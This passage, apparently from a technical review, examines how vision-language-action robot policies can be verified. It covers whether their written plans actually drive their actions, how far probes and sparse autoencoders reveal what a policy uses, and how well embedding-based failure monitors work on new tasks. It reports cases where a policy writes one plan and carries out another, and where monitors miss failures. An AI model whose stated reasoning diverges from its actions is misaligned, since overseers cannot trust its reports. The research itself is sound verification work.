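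In a case study of motorway driving, Kou and colleagues consider the unsafe action of developers training a perception module that detects small debris poorly. The possible causes include too few examples of debris, poor labels and a network unsuited to small moving objects. From these, they derive requirements for a dedicated dataset with labelling standards and for a better network architecture. Both requirements are sensible, but they govern the developers' work and do not specify how small a piece of debris the module must detect or from what distance.

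They also study only models that keep functional modules with explicit interfaces, and leave out models that collapse everything into one network. OpenVLA is much closer to the second kind. Before anyone could analyse a VLA this way, its developers would have to create an interface that an analyst can identify.

### Readable intermediate outputs

Developers can create one by training the policy to generate text before it moves. π0.5 generates a subtask such as "pick up the plate". Other policies generate longer text, which *VLA-Thinker* (2026) says usually covers the goal, the current view, the relationships between objects and possible subgoals. The hierarchical policies mentioned earlier can draw a path on the image.

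An engineer can specify such an output directly. For the cell, the requirement might be "When the instruction names a part, the policy shall write the name of that part in at least 99% of attempts." The tester can check this by comparing the text with the instruction, and doesn't need a probe. A planned path is better still, because it can be measured in millimetres once the software converts it to positions on the bench. The engineer can check that the path stays at least 20 mm from the clamp, and then that the gripper stays within 10 mm of the path.

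The cleanest arrangement uses true-or-false statements. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a VLM uses camera images to label statements such as "there are no objects on top of the table" as true or false. A conventional search program then plans a sequence of ready-made skills, such as grasping, dumping and wiping, that leads from the statements that are currently true to the goal. The system learned its planning rules from fewer than 15 human demonstrations, and a four-legged Spot robot used them for two long tasks in new surroundings. In one, it had to tip an eraser out of a bin before it could wipe a table.

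The planner receives the VLM's visual statements, never its embeddings. A person can check each statement against the scene and trace the consequence of an error. If the VLM wrongly reports that the table is clear, the planner may start wiping with a glass still on it and break the glass. An engineer could work back from that damage to a permitted error rate for the statement, much as for the part detector.

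Athalye and colleagues let the VLM answer "unknown" and treat that as "false". This is cautious for a statement such as "the table is clear" but would be dangerous for "a person is within reach", so a specification would have to define how to treat "unknown" for each statement. Their method also needs a set of working skills in advance, and those skills may themselves be learned policies.

### The bypass problem

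Most VLAs that write text do not work like this planner. Their action head receives the text and the embeddings of the image, so the text is only one of two channels. With $o$ for the observation, $z$ for the written text and $a$ for the action, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write such a policy as

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\,\pi(z \mid o).$$

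Because $\pi(a \mid z, o)$ depends on $o$ as well as $z$, the action head can bypass the text. In the robot cell, the policy might write "pick up the left part" and then move to the part on the right, because the picture resembles demonstrations in which people picked that one. Even if the text and the movement agree, the action head may have worked out the movement from the picture alone, in which case correct text does not assure that later movements will be correct.

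To rule out the bypass, a tester would have to overwrite the policy's text. If a driving policy has written "keep lane" and the tester changes it to "turn right", the planned path should turn right, whatever the camera shows. Foutter and colleagues regard such interventions as generally impractical to train on directly, so they check whether the text and the action agree. They prove that a policy that acts through its text always passes a perfect check of this kind, but they point out that a policy can also pass every time while computing its actions another way.

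Even agreement between a model's written manoeuvre and its planned path is not assured. In one study, a driving model trained on US data was tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judging consistency. After ordinary training on demonstrations, the path matched the written manoeuvre in 60.1% of cases. Further training with a reward for consistency raised this to 82.5%, with a trajectory error about 4% higher than after training for accuracy alone. The share of answers that were consistent at every step, from the scene description to the path, rose from 27.7% to 61.4%. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the step, so its judgements add some error to these figures.

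They also painted hazards such as a fire or a fallen cyclist into 66 scenes. Their model recognized the hazard in its text and planned a matching response in 7.6% of them, or about five scenes. Alpamayo-1.5, a published driving VLA, did so in about three. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is therefore a difference of about two scenes. In one cyclist scene, a version of their model trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. All of these tests compare planned paths with recordings or rely on Gemini's judgement, and no car drove the paths.

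Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, tested whether a robot arm policy's written reasoning affects its success. They trained a version of π0-FAST to write its reasoning before acting, then tested it in simulation with changed joint limits, which the training had not covered. The success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points for the original π0-FAST, which writes nothing, and by 32.0 for the version that had learned to write by copying annotated examples. Yin and colleagues conclude that this version's text played no part in coping with the change. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since a policy could use its text and still lose as much.

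They then trained the policy further by trial and error, with a reward for completing the task. Its loss fell to 24.4 points, and rose to 27.7 when the text was hidden. The policy now used the text, but 4.3 of the 7.6 points of improvement remained without it. The reward included a small bonus for correctly formatted text but did not depend on what the text meant. A policy trained this way can benefit from its text without following it, and a specification of the text is useful only if the policy follows it.

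*Do What You Say* (2025) proposes checking, while the robot operates, whether the physical outcome of its actions matches its written plan. It calls the mismatch between them the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". Such a check could stop the arm when the plan names one part and the gripper moves toward another. Because it judges the action against the text, it would be useful even if the action head ignored the text completely. It would not catch a case in which the backbone mistakes a fork for a banana, writes "banana" and picks up the fork, because the same mistake affects both the text and the action.

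Removing the second channel works for the search program, which needs only a list of statements. An action head needs more, because "pick up the plate" does not locate the plate's edge to within 10 mm. If the head receives images to find the edge, it can again choose a different plate. A planned path includes the missing positions, so a conventional controller could follow it without seeing the image, but only for tasks that a path describes well, which probably excludes folding a shirt.

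### Reusing the backbone in another robot

The drawback of specifying the whole policy is that reusing the backbone requires new tests. As with measured behaviour, each customer who builds a different robot on the same frozen backbone needs about 3,000 new failure-free rollouts to show a failure rate below 0.1%. Ten customers need 30,000 rollouts, or 500 hours at one minute each. They can't rely on each other's results, because no requirement refers to anything the ten robots have in common. If all ten adopt a new version of the backbone, they have to repeat the rollouts.

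Some of the work carries over. Yu and colleagues wrote their argument as templates with placeholders, so the next developer can reuse its structure and needs to supply only new evidence. A customer with the same arm and a different policy can also keep the filter's proof, because it assumes nothing about the policy. The filter still protects the clamp when the backbone changes, and only the hazards it misses need new rollouts. The backbone's object recognition matters most for those hazards, such as the fork in the blender, but whole-policy specification gives the backbone's supplier nothing to certify.

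## Whether information readable in an embedding decides the action

A supplier who wants to certify a backbone alone needs to specify a property of the embeddings that affects the robot's motion. The draft height requirement, with its supplied weights and 40 mm tolerance, does this only if the action head relies on the height that the probe reads. If the head gets the height from somewhere else, the backbone could pass every test and the gripper could still hit the clamp.

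Language researchers argued about this gap between reading and use years before anyone probed a robot policy.

### What a successful probe shows

A probe may predict a property accurately partly because the probe itself has learned the task. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict the part of speech of English words, out of 45 possible tags, from the embeddings of the language model ELMo. They then built a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these random tags, so a probe can predict them correctly only by memorizing which tag each word has.

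They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. For a linear probe it was

$$97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0$$

percentage points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the second could have learned almost any labelling. Even the linear probe memorized a good deal.

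Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A probe on ELMo's first layer had slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than one on its second layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second-layer probe was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). An engineer who picks a layer by probe accuracy alone may pick the one that is easiest for a probe to memorize from.

A probe trained to predict gripper height from an embedding can score well by recognizing the scene, even if the embedding doesn't encode height. Suppose an engineer records 40 scenes, each with a shelf at its own height, and the gripper always works near the shelf. The probe can then give roughly the right height from the scene alone. As a control, the engineer could assign each scene a random height and train a second probe to predict those heights. If the second probe does nearly as well on new images of the same scenes,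 the first probe's score is little evidence that the embedding encodes height.

Even when a probe passes such a control, the network may not use the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one network's embeddings with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When the same network was trained on equally many pairs with mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy was 82.9%.

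Much of that information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. With random initial embeddings, the two accuracies fell to about 63% and 64%. A VLM backbone also contains information learned from the web, most of which is unrelated to moving an arm.

Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks on an artificial task, deciding whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random places in half of the strings, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe still identified the strings containing a "c" with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information. VLM backbones have 2,048 or 4,096 numbers per token, which leaves plenty of room for it.

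Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, traces the problem to the procedure. Researchers train the network, save its embeddings and then train the probe on them, so the probe's score doesn't take the network's output into account. He cites mixed evidence on whether networks use the information that probes detect. One group found that networks tended to rely on properties that were easy to extract, while another found a mismatch between the layers where probes did well and the layers that mattered for learning a task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, still urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

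Ravichander and colleagues accept that probes are useful when another network will later be trained on the embeddings, because they show what information that network could use. A supplier who sells a frozen backbone could therefore honestly claim that the gripper's height is available at layer 20, but the customer would still have to find out whether the action head uses it.

### Decoding an instruction and following it

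The largest study of this question in robot policies is *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026). They ran more than 420,000 rollouts with five VLAs (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5 and X-VLA, a policy with about a billion parameters designed for many kinds of robot). They used ACT, the small policy for two-armed robots, which takes no instruction, as a control.

They report that a linear probe on the late layers of each VLA identified the category of instruction, such as ordinary, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. Their detailed results give this accuracy only for π0.5 (99.3%). For OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T, they list how accurately probes identified the task (at least 97.7%).

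The robot's behaviour did not match what the probe could read. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs (96.7%), compared with 26 of 30 (86.7%) when they gave the ordinary instruction. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the "don't" had any effect. People who record demonstrations have little reason to record a robot not doing something, so training may never have required π0.5 to learn the word.

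An empty instruction had a much larger effect, and its size depended on the scene. In LIBERO's object tasks, the objects on the table largely indicate what to do. In its goal tasks, ten tasks share one scene, and only the instruction distinguishes them.

| Policy | Object tasks, correct instruction (%) | Object tasks, empty instruction (%) | Goal tasks, correct instruction (%) | Goal tasks, empty instruction (%) |
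|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs an instruction when the scene makes the task clear, as Fei and colleagues also found. SmolVLA is the exception among the five models, failing all 500 episodes without an instruction. Grant and colleagues conclude that the other four encode the instruction but give it less weight than the image whenever the image is enough to identify the task. The π0.5 and SmolVLA figures each come from 500 episodes, but all 50 episodes of a task began from the same layout, so each figure covers only ten situations.

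The same decodable quantity can decide the action in one scene and be irrelevant in another. A supplier who proved on the goal tasks that OpenVLA-OFT follows the instruction encoded in its embeddings would be wrong to assume that it also does so on the object tasks.

### Replacing activations inside the action head

Grant and colleagues also recorded the activations in the last two layers of π0.5's action head while the robot did task A. They then gave the robot the scene and instruction of task B and, at every step, overwrote the live activations in those layers with the recorded ones.

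To decide which task the robot was following, they compared its motion $a_t$ at each step with the motions recorded for the two tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B).$$

If the motion has a cosine of 0.80 with task A's and 0.30 with task B's, then $\Delta_t$ is 0.50 and the step counts for A. If the cosines are 0.62 and 0.60, the difference is too small to mean much. The headline figures exclude such ties, where the cosines differ by at most 0.05. The override rate is the share of the remaining cases that count for A.

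| Policy | Episodes | Override rate without ties (%) | Override rate with ties (%) | Success at the instructed task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8 | 52.8 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

For π0.5 the ties make no difference, because only 0.3% of steps were ties. On X-VLA ties made up 60% of steps, so the 99.8% figure covers fewer than half of the steps. The figures with ties for X-VLA and GR00T are also hard to compare with the rest, because they come from the gripper's velocity instead of the full action. SmolVLA's scoring method has no ties to exclude. The ACT control contributed nothing here, because the injection did not change its output.

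In every VLA the robot almost never completed the task it had been told to do. A random change of the same size also disrupted π0.5, but did not steer it. Over 200 episodes with random directions, the motion was closer to task A's in 45.5% of cases, about what chance would give. A separate test mixed the recorded and live activations,

$$h = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{live}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{recorded}},$$

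and counted how many of 35 episodes followed task A. The count was 0 with no recording mixed in, 4 at $\alpha = 0.25$, 34 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 35 from 0.75 upwards.

Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the policies store "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed places in the workspace, and that this explains why they fail when someone moves an object. The injection is weak evidence for that, because it would send the robot to the recorded place whatever the policy had learned. It overwrites the last two of the action head's 18 layers, and little more than a conversion to motion commands follows them, so the current picture can barely influence the motion. The researchers confirm that the injection reproduces the recorded action exactly if the head also starts from the same random noise.

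The lower figure for SmolVLA is also hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues attribute it to the way SmolVLA interleaves its backbone and action head. But because of how SmolVLA's software is built, their injection replaced only one part of each layer's output, so the intervention was weaker than on π0.5. The contrast within SmolVLA is clearer because they used the same method throughout. Injecting into the action head overrode the task in 78.6% of cases and usually sent the arm to the wrong place. Injecting into the backbone overrode the task in 25.6% of cases, and the arm tended to stall.

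They repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm, using π0.5 fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. The unmodified policy succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. For two of the tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one, they injected the recording of each while instructing the robot to do the other. The table shows how often the arm performed the recorded task.

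| Condition | Told to move the toy, block recording | Told to stack blocks, toy recording |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction of equal size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight failures, the arm reached for the toy first and changed course only after failing to grip it. The team then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. With the injection, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on nothing, or on the wrong block if one was there. Without the injection, the policy went to the object's new position, which counts against the idea that it only replays fixed coordinates.

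In π0.5 the backbone's embeddings do not depend on the action head, so during the injection they still described the real scene and instruction. A probe would have read the right task and positions throughout while the arm carried out a different task. The situation is artificial because someone had to tamper with the head, but a badly trained head could have a similar effect.

### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot working

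A probe extracts one quantity that someone has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, breaks a whole activation down into thousands of candidate features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that each one means something, such as "the gripper is closing". Grant and colleagues trained over 520 of them. In slightly simplified notation, the autoencoder computes

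$$z = \text{Top}_{64}\big(W(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W^\top z + b,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\text{Top}_{64}$ keeps the 64 largest values and sets the others to zero, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. If $\hat h$ is close to $h$, the 64 features seem to contain nearly everything in the activation.

To test this, the researchers replaced the activation with its reconstruction and let the robot continue. They compared autoencoders that reconstructed each action token's activation separately with autoencoders that reconstructed only the average across action tokens and wrote the result back to every token position.

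| Policy | Unmodified (%) | Tokens handled separately (%) | Tokens averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |

The averaging autoencoder for π0.5 had an $R^2$ above 0.95, but success still fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. This can happen when averaging removes small differences that affect the action. For example, two action tokens might have the values 10.1 and 9.9 in one scene and −10.1 and −9.9 in another. Averaging replaces both values with 10 in the first scene and −10 in the second. The errors are tiny compared with the variation between scenes, so $R^2$ is 0.9999. If the robot relied on the 0.2 difference between the tokens to open the gripper now and close it on the next step, averaging has removed that information.

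How the researchers wrote the result back also mattered. Replacing the activation throws away everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Adding only the change caused by an edit keeps it:

$$h' = h + W^\top(z' - z),$$

where $z'$ contains the edited features. With this method, success for the averaging autoencoders rose from 0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2% to 82% on GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA, each in a single matched test. They did not report the comparison for π0.5. If the edit is small, this formula leaves the activation almost untouched, so the recovery suggests that the robots had needed the part that the autoencoder dropped. It does not make the 64 features a complete description.

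*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap between reconstruction accuracy and task success on the original OpenVLA. At layer 16 the autoencoder explained 99.9% of the variance, yet success fell from 68% to zero when the policy used its reconstruction. Success was above zero only at the last layer, where it was 34.8%. On π0.5, which outputs continuous motion, success stayed above 95% at every layer tested. OpenVLA outputs its actions as bins, so a small error can make it choose the wrong bin, and the errors add up. The failed robots typically slowed until they barely moved and stayed that way, because the unchanging image did not prompt them to move.

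$R^2$ alone is therefore a poor acceptance criterion for either a probe or an autoencoder. It measures the size of errors, but the robot's actions depend on their direction. Averaging over tokens is especially suspect, because the probes of Buurmeijer and colleagues also read an average. The damage from averaging depends on the layer. When Grant and colleagues averaged the tokens in layers 14 to 17 of π0.5's backbone, the policy kept 60% to 85% success, but when they did so in layers 0 to 12, success fell to zero.

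To find the features that drive behaviour, Jin and colleagues start from the robot's movements. Their software picks out the points where the gripper's path changes, groups similar ones into events such as a grasp or a release, and ranks features by whether their activity changes at those events. They then run the robot with the top features suppressed. On OpenVLA, suppressing single features chosen this way measurably lowered the success rate.

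With the same procedure on π0.5, changing single features in the backbone had little effect, but suppressing highly ranked features in the action head caused failure under nearly every ranking method. If suppressing almost any highly ranked feature stops the robot, the failure is weak evidence that a particular feature represented "grasp". The method also uses only the gripper's path, so it cannot detect an object that slips while the gripper continues as planned.

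The backbone's lack of response does not prove that it ignores those features either. Suppose an action head uses the larger of two numbers, and both equal the height, 5. The head relies entirely on the height, but setting one number to zero leaves the motion unchanged because the larger number is still 5. Grant and colleagues suspect this kind of redundancy in their results, where removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the policy.

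### Edits to the backbone that change the task

The best evidence for the probing view comes from the same group. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then edited the backbone's activations at those positions, using edits calculated from earlier runs with the true instruction. If the backbone's embeddings determine which task the robot does, the right edit should make it do the original task without the instruction.

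| Policy | True instruction (%) | Filler (%) | Filler with edit (%) | Filler with random edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93 | 8 | 91 | 4 |
| SmolVLA | 92 | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 96 | 2 | 56 | 3 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 91 | 3 | 93 | 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 20 | 27 | 20 |

The edit worked on four of the five policies, and edits taken from a different task did not. On π0.5 and SmolVLA, the edit in the table replaced the activations with their averages under the true instruction. On the others, it added the average difference between activations under the true instruction and under the filler. On π0.5, adding the same vector to every instruction token at layer 2 was enough to reach 75% success. This is close to finding a simple direction in the backbone that selects the task, as a supporter of probing would hope. On SmolVLA, a single vector failed every time, and the edit had to differ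 from token to token.

The edits restored a task that the policy already performed in that scene, and the experiments did not test whether an edit could overrule a conflicting instruction. In a first attempt on π0.5, edits worked only at layers 2 and 5 and had no effect at layers 9 and 13, although a probe could identify the category of instruction almost perfectly from the late layers. This may be because π0.5's action head reads every backbone layer, so an edit at layer 9 does not change what the head's first nine layers read.

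A test inside π0.5's action head suggests the opposite. Researchers used statistical analysis to find the 20 of the 1,024 numbers in its last layer that best distinguished four tasks. They then replaced those 20 with their values from another task, and in three of the five task pairs the robot still completed its original task every time. The task could be decoded from these numbers, but performing it did not depend on them. However, replacing 15 numbers linked to the direction of movement had equally little effect, so the test may have changed too little to show anything.

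Removing a direction altogether is a harsher intervention. For an activation $h$ and probe weights $w$, the projection

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

leaves the probe nothing to read. With $h = (2, 1)$ and $w = (3, 4)$ the reading is 10, and the formula gives $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$, for which it is 0. Grant and colleagues fitted probes that predicted the robot's action with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.98, removed their directions in this way and report that the rollouts failed. They conclude that the network relies on those directions. That is plausible, especially since the probe-based corrections of Buurmeijer and colleagues also changed what the robot did, but a failed rollout is strong evidence only if removing an arbitrary direction leaves the robot working.

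Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the places where language enters the action head, in π0.5 and in GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways, from swapping in a synonym to deleting it. To find the layers that matter, they asked how much the error of the prediction changes when the activation from the original instruction replaces the one from the altered instruction:

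$$\text{effect}(\ell) = \mathcal M(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{original}}) - \mathcal M(a_\ell^{\text{altered}}),$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the error of the action head's prediction compared with the demonstrated motion. A large effect means that layer $\ell$ carries something the action depends on. Making this replacement at every layer takes a lot of computation, so they first estimated the effects from gradients, which give the sensitivity of the error to small changes in each activation. They made the actual replacement only at the layers that the estimates singled out. The estimates closely matched the measured effects in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5.

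Both policies reacted strongly to a missing instruction and especially to a reversed direction, such as "left" for "right", but comparatively little to rewording or to the name of an object that was not in the scene. A robot told to fetch an absent teapot may well fetch its usual object instead. In GR00T N1.7, reversed directions had some of the largest estimated effects on the predicted motion, although the overall pattern of activations changed relatively little. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that "left" and "right" lie very close together in the embeddings. If so, a monitor that looks for unusual embeddings would probably miss a reversed direction despite its large effect on the motion.

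This study did not run a robot, even in simulation. Wulff and Cangelosi note that their method shows whether and where language influences the action, but not whether the policy interprets the language correctly.

### What a probe-based specification has to show

The height requirement assumed two links, one from the true height to the probe's reading and one from the reading to the motion. If $r$ is the probe's reading and $v$ is everything else the action head receives, including the rest of the embedding, the other layers, the robot's measured state and the random noise, then the motion is $a(r, v)$. The requirement protects the clamp only if three things are true.

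| To be shown | Test for the height requirement | Result that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is decodable | Compare the reading with measured heights on new images, and fit a second probe to random heights as a control | More than 1% of the readings are over 40 mm off, or the control probe does almost as well |
| The action depends on it | Shift the reading by 50 mm during operation, and compare with a random change of the same size | The arm moves no differently from the way it moves under the random change |
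| No other path overrides it | Keep the reading correct and vary the light, the instruction, the starting pose and the noise | The gripper comes too close to the clamp although the reading is right |

The intervention in the second row also measures how far an error in the reading moves the arm, which the draft requirement left out. Suppose that shifting the reading by 50 mm moves the arm by 25 mm, and that the ratio holds for other shifts. If the arm can be off by at most 40 mm, the supplier could be allowed an error of 80 mm in the reading. If the same 50 mm shift moves the arm by 100 mm, the tolerance has to shrink to 20 mm. If the arm doesn't move at all, no tolerance on the reading protects the clamp, and the requirement is pointless even if the backbone meets it.

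A policy can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Suppose the toy head, which multiplies two numbers by 3 and −1 and adds the results, must not move the finger more than 10 mm. A probe reads the first number perfectly, and the specification keeps that number at or below 3. The movement is then at most 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 mm as long as the second number stays between −1 and 2. If dim light pushes the second number to −5, the embedding (3, −5) moves the finger 14 mm and it hits the part, even though the probe's reading was correct and the action depended on the number it read.

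In real policies, information may also reach the action without passing through the probed embedding. MolmoBot sends joint readings directly to its action head, which could compute the gripper's height from them without the backbone. In OpenVLA-OFT, the image can determine which task the robot performs, regardless of the instruction. The action head in π0.5 receives input from 18 backbone layers, so a probe on any one of them, such as layer 11, covers only part of that input.

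The supplier can run the first test alone, with the frozen backbone and a set of measured heights. The other two require the customer's action head, and the third requires complete rollouts under varied conditions. To show that the policy fails less than 0.1% of the time when the reading is correct, the customer would need as many failure-free rollouts as for testing the policy without a probe. A designer could avoid most of that work by giving the action head only the listed readings, but it would then lose any spatial detail not on the list.

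## Whether checks trained on known tasks hold on new tasks

The draft height requirement for the probing view applied only when "the task is on the attached list". A robot's owner will eventually want it to do a task that is not on the list. The part detector's specification would still apply, because it described the scene and the light, not the task. A check fitted to recorded embeddings is supported only by those recordings, and only an experiment can show whether it works on other embeddings.

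Failure detectors are the best test case. A failure detector is a small network that reads a policy's embeddings while the robot works and scores how likely the attempt is to fail. Researchers have tested several on tasks left out of the detectors' training.

### How SAFE turns embeddings into an alarm

*SAFE* (2025), by Gu, Ju and colleagues, reads the policy's last layer before the policy converts it into action tokens or motion. That layer is the end of the backbone in OpenVLA and π0-FAST, but the end of the action head in π0, so the π0 results provide little evidence about the backbone's output.

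Each prediction produces several arrays, for instance one for every action token. The researchers reduced them to a single array $\mathbf e_t$ by taking the first, the last or the average, whichever worked best in held-back runs of the training tasks. A network $g$ with two layers then gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(\mathbf e_\tau)\big).$$

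Suppose normal motion adds 0.02 to the score per step and a stuck arm adds 0.9. After 50 normal steps the score is 1.0, and three stuck steps raise it to 3.7. With a threshold of 3, the alarm sounds on the third stuck step. A second version uses an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps, and outputs the score directly. Either version adds less than a millisecond to each prediction.

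Training requires only one label for each complete attempt, success or failure, which saves a great deal of labelling. But the network learns to give high values at every step of a failed attempt, including early steps when the robot was still working normally.

### Conformal calibration and its condition

The threshold comes from conformal calibration, the ranking method that Gupta used to set limits on joint movements. In its simplest form, an engineer runs the policy on the known tasks, keeps $n$ successful attempts that played no part in training the detector, and notes the highest score in each. For a permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these maxima, where

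$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 19 successful attempts and $\alpha$ = 10%, $k$ is 18. The maximum of the next successful attempt is equally likely to take any of 20 places in the ranking, and only two of them are above the 18th value, so the false-alarm rate is at most 10%. With 14 attempts and $\alpha$ = 5%, $k$ would be 15, but there are only 14 values, so the threshold is infinite and the alarm never sounds.

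SAFE uses a version in which the threshold changes during the attempt. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of the successful attempts plus a margin for the spread in their scores. The ranking sets the size of the margin.

The argument assumes that the attempts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the results. Twenty attempts on the same robot, drawn from the same mix of tasks, are exchangeable if conditions don't change over time, but not if the robot puts a lid on a pot in the first 19 and unfolds a cloth in the 20th. A successful attempt at unfolding the cloth might add 0.05 to the score per step, reaching 5 after 100 steps instead of 2. Every success on the cloth task could then set off the alarm without contradicting the theorem, which only applies to exchangeable attempts.

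Even where the condition holds, the guarantee limits only false alarms on successful attempts, so a detector that never raises an alarm would meet it while missing every failure.

### Detecting failures on tasks left out of training

Most studies report AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5. Gu and colleagues held out some tasks from training: 3 of 10 in LIBERO, 1 of 4 for each robot in SimplerEnv, and 3 of 13 on a real Franka arm. The table gives the average AUROC for the network with the running total.

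| Policy | Test | Tasks in training | Tasks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO, simulated | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| π0 | LIBERO, simulated | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO, simulated | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| π0 (reproduction) | SimplerEnv, simulated | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| π0-FAST | Franka arm, real | 0.868 | 0.642 |

With OpenVLA and π0 on LIBERO, the detector does as well on new tasks as on known ones. It loses about a quarter of its advantage over guessing with π0-FAST, and about an eighth on SimplerEnv. LIBERO ends an attempt when it succeeds but lets a failing one run to the time limit, so a detector that merely counted steps would look perfect. To avoid this, the researchers compared scores at the length of the shortest attempt at each task, which makes these figures more credible.

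On the real arm, most of the advantage over guessing disappears. None of the other detectors tested there did better on the new tasks. They suspect that the real tasks, which ranged from pressing a button to unfolding a cloth, were too varied for their failures to share a pattern. The policy's training may matter as much. In the LIBERO tests, the policy had trained on the benchmark, so the "new" tasks were new only to the detector, while on the real arm it had no further training for any of the 13 tasks.

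With thresholds calibrated on the training tasks, the rate of false alarms on successful attempts at new tasks exceeded the target in three of the five settings.

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) tried to correct SAFE's labels. They first trained a detector on warning signs in the commands, such as a frozen arm or two successive plans that disagree. Then they marked by hand the moment of failure in the 15% of training attempts where the detector was least certain. They trained on three LIBERO tasks and tested on the other seven, all in simulation. For complete attempts at new tasks, their simpler network scored 0.818 on π0 and 0.826 on π0-FAST, compared with 0.862 and 0.908 on the training tasks. On OpenVLA it scored 0.503, no better than guessing, and it did no better on the training tasks.

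They also retrained SAFE's detector on their own data. It scored 0.545 on new tasks with OpenVLA, while its developers had reported 0.735 for the same policy and the same ten tasks. Training on three tasks instead of seven may explain part of the gap. In any case, a supplier who quoted the higher figure would have to state which tasks the detector was trained on.

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) held out each of ten simulated LIBERO tasks in turn and disturbed the conditions, for example by moving the camera or rewording the instruction. OpenVLA still succeeded in 751 of 1,400 disturbed attempts, so a monitor cannot simply treat unfamiliar inputs as failures. The paper's predictor combines the type of disturbance, 14 statistics of the commands so far, and a compressed average of the embeddings. After 60 actions, it scored 0.850 on the held-out tasks, and 0.791 without the embeddings.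 The embeddings therefore add some signal, but most of it was available from the commands and the type of disturbance.

The same study shows that a predictor with a good AUROC can still be a poor alarm. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the predictor had flagged 84% of the eventual failures at least once by the 60th action, but also 51% of the eventual successes, so stopping the arm at the first alarm would have interrupted about half of the successful attempts. The ten tasks are also similar, since all are variations on putting a black bowl on a plate.

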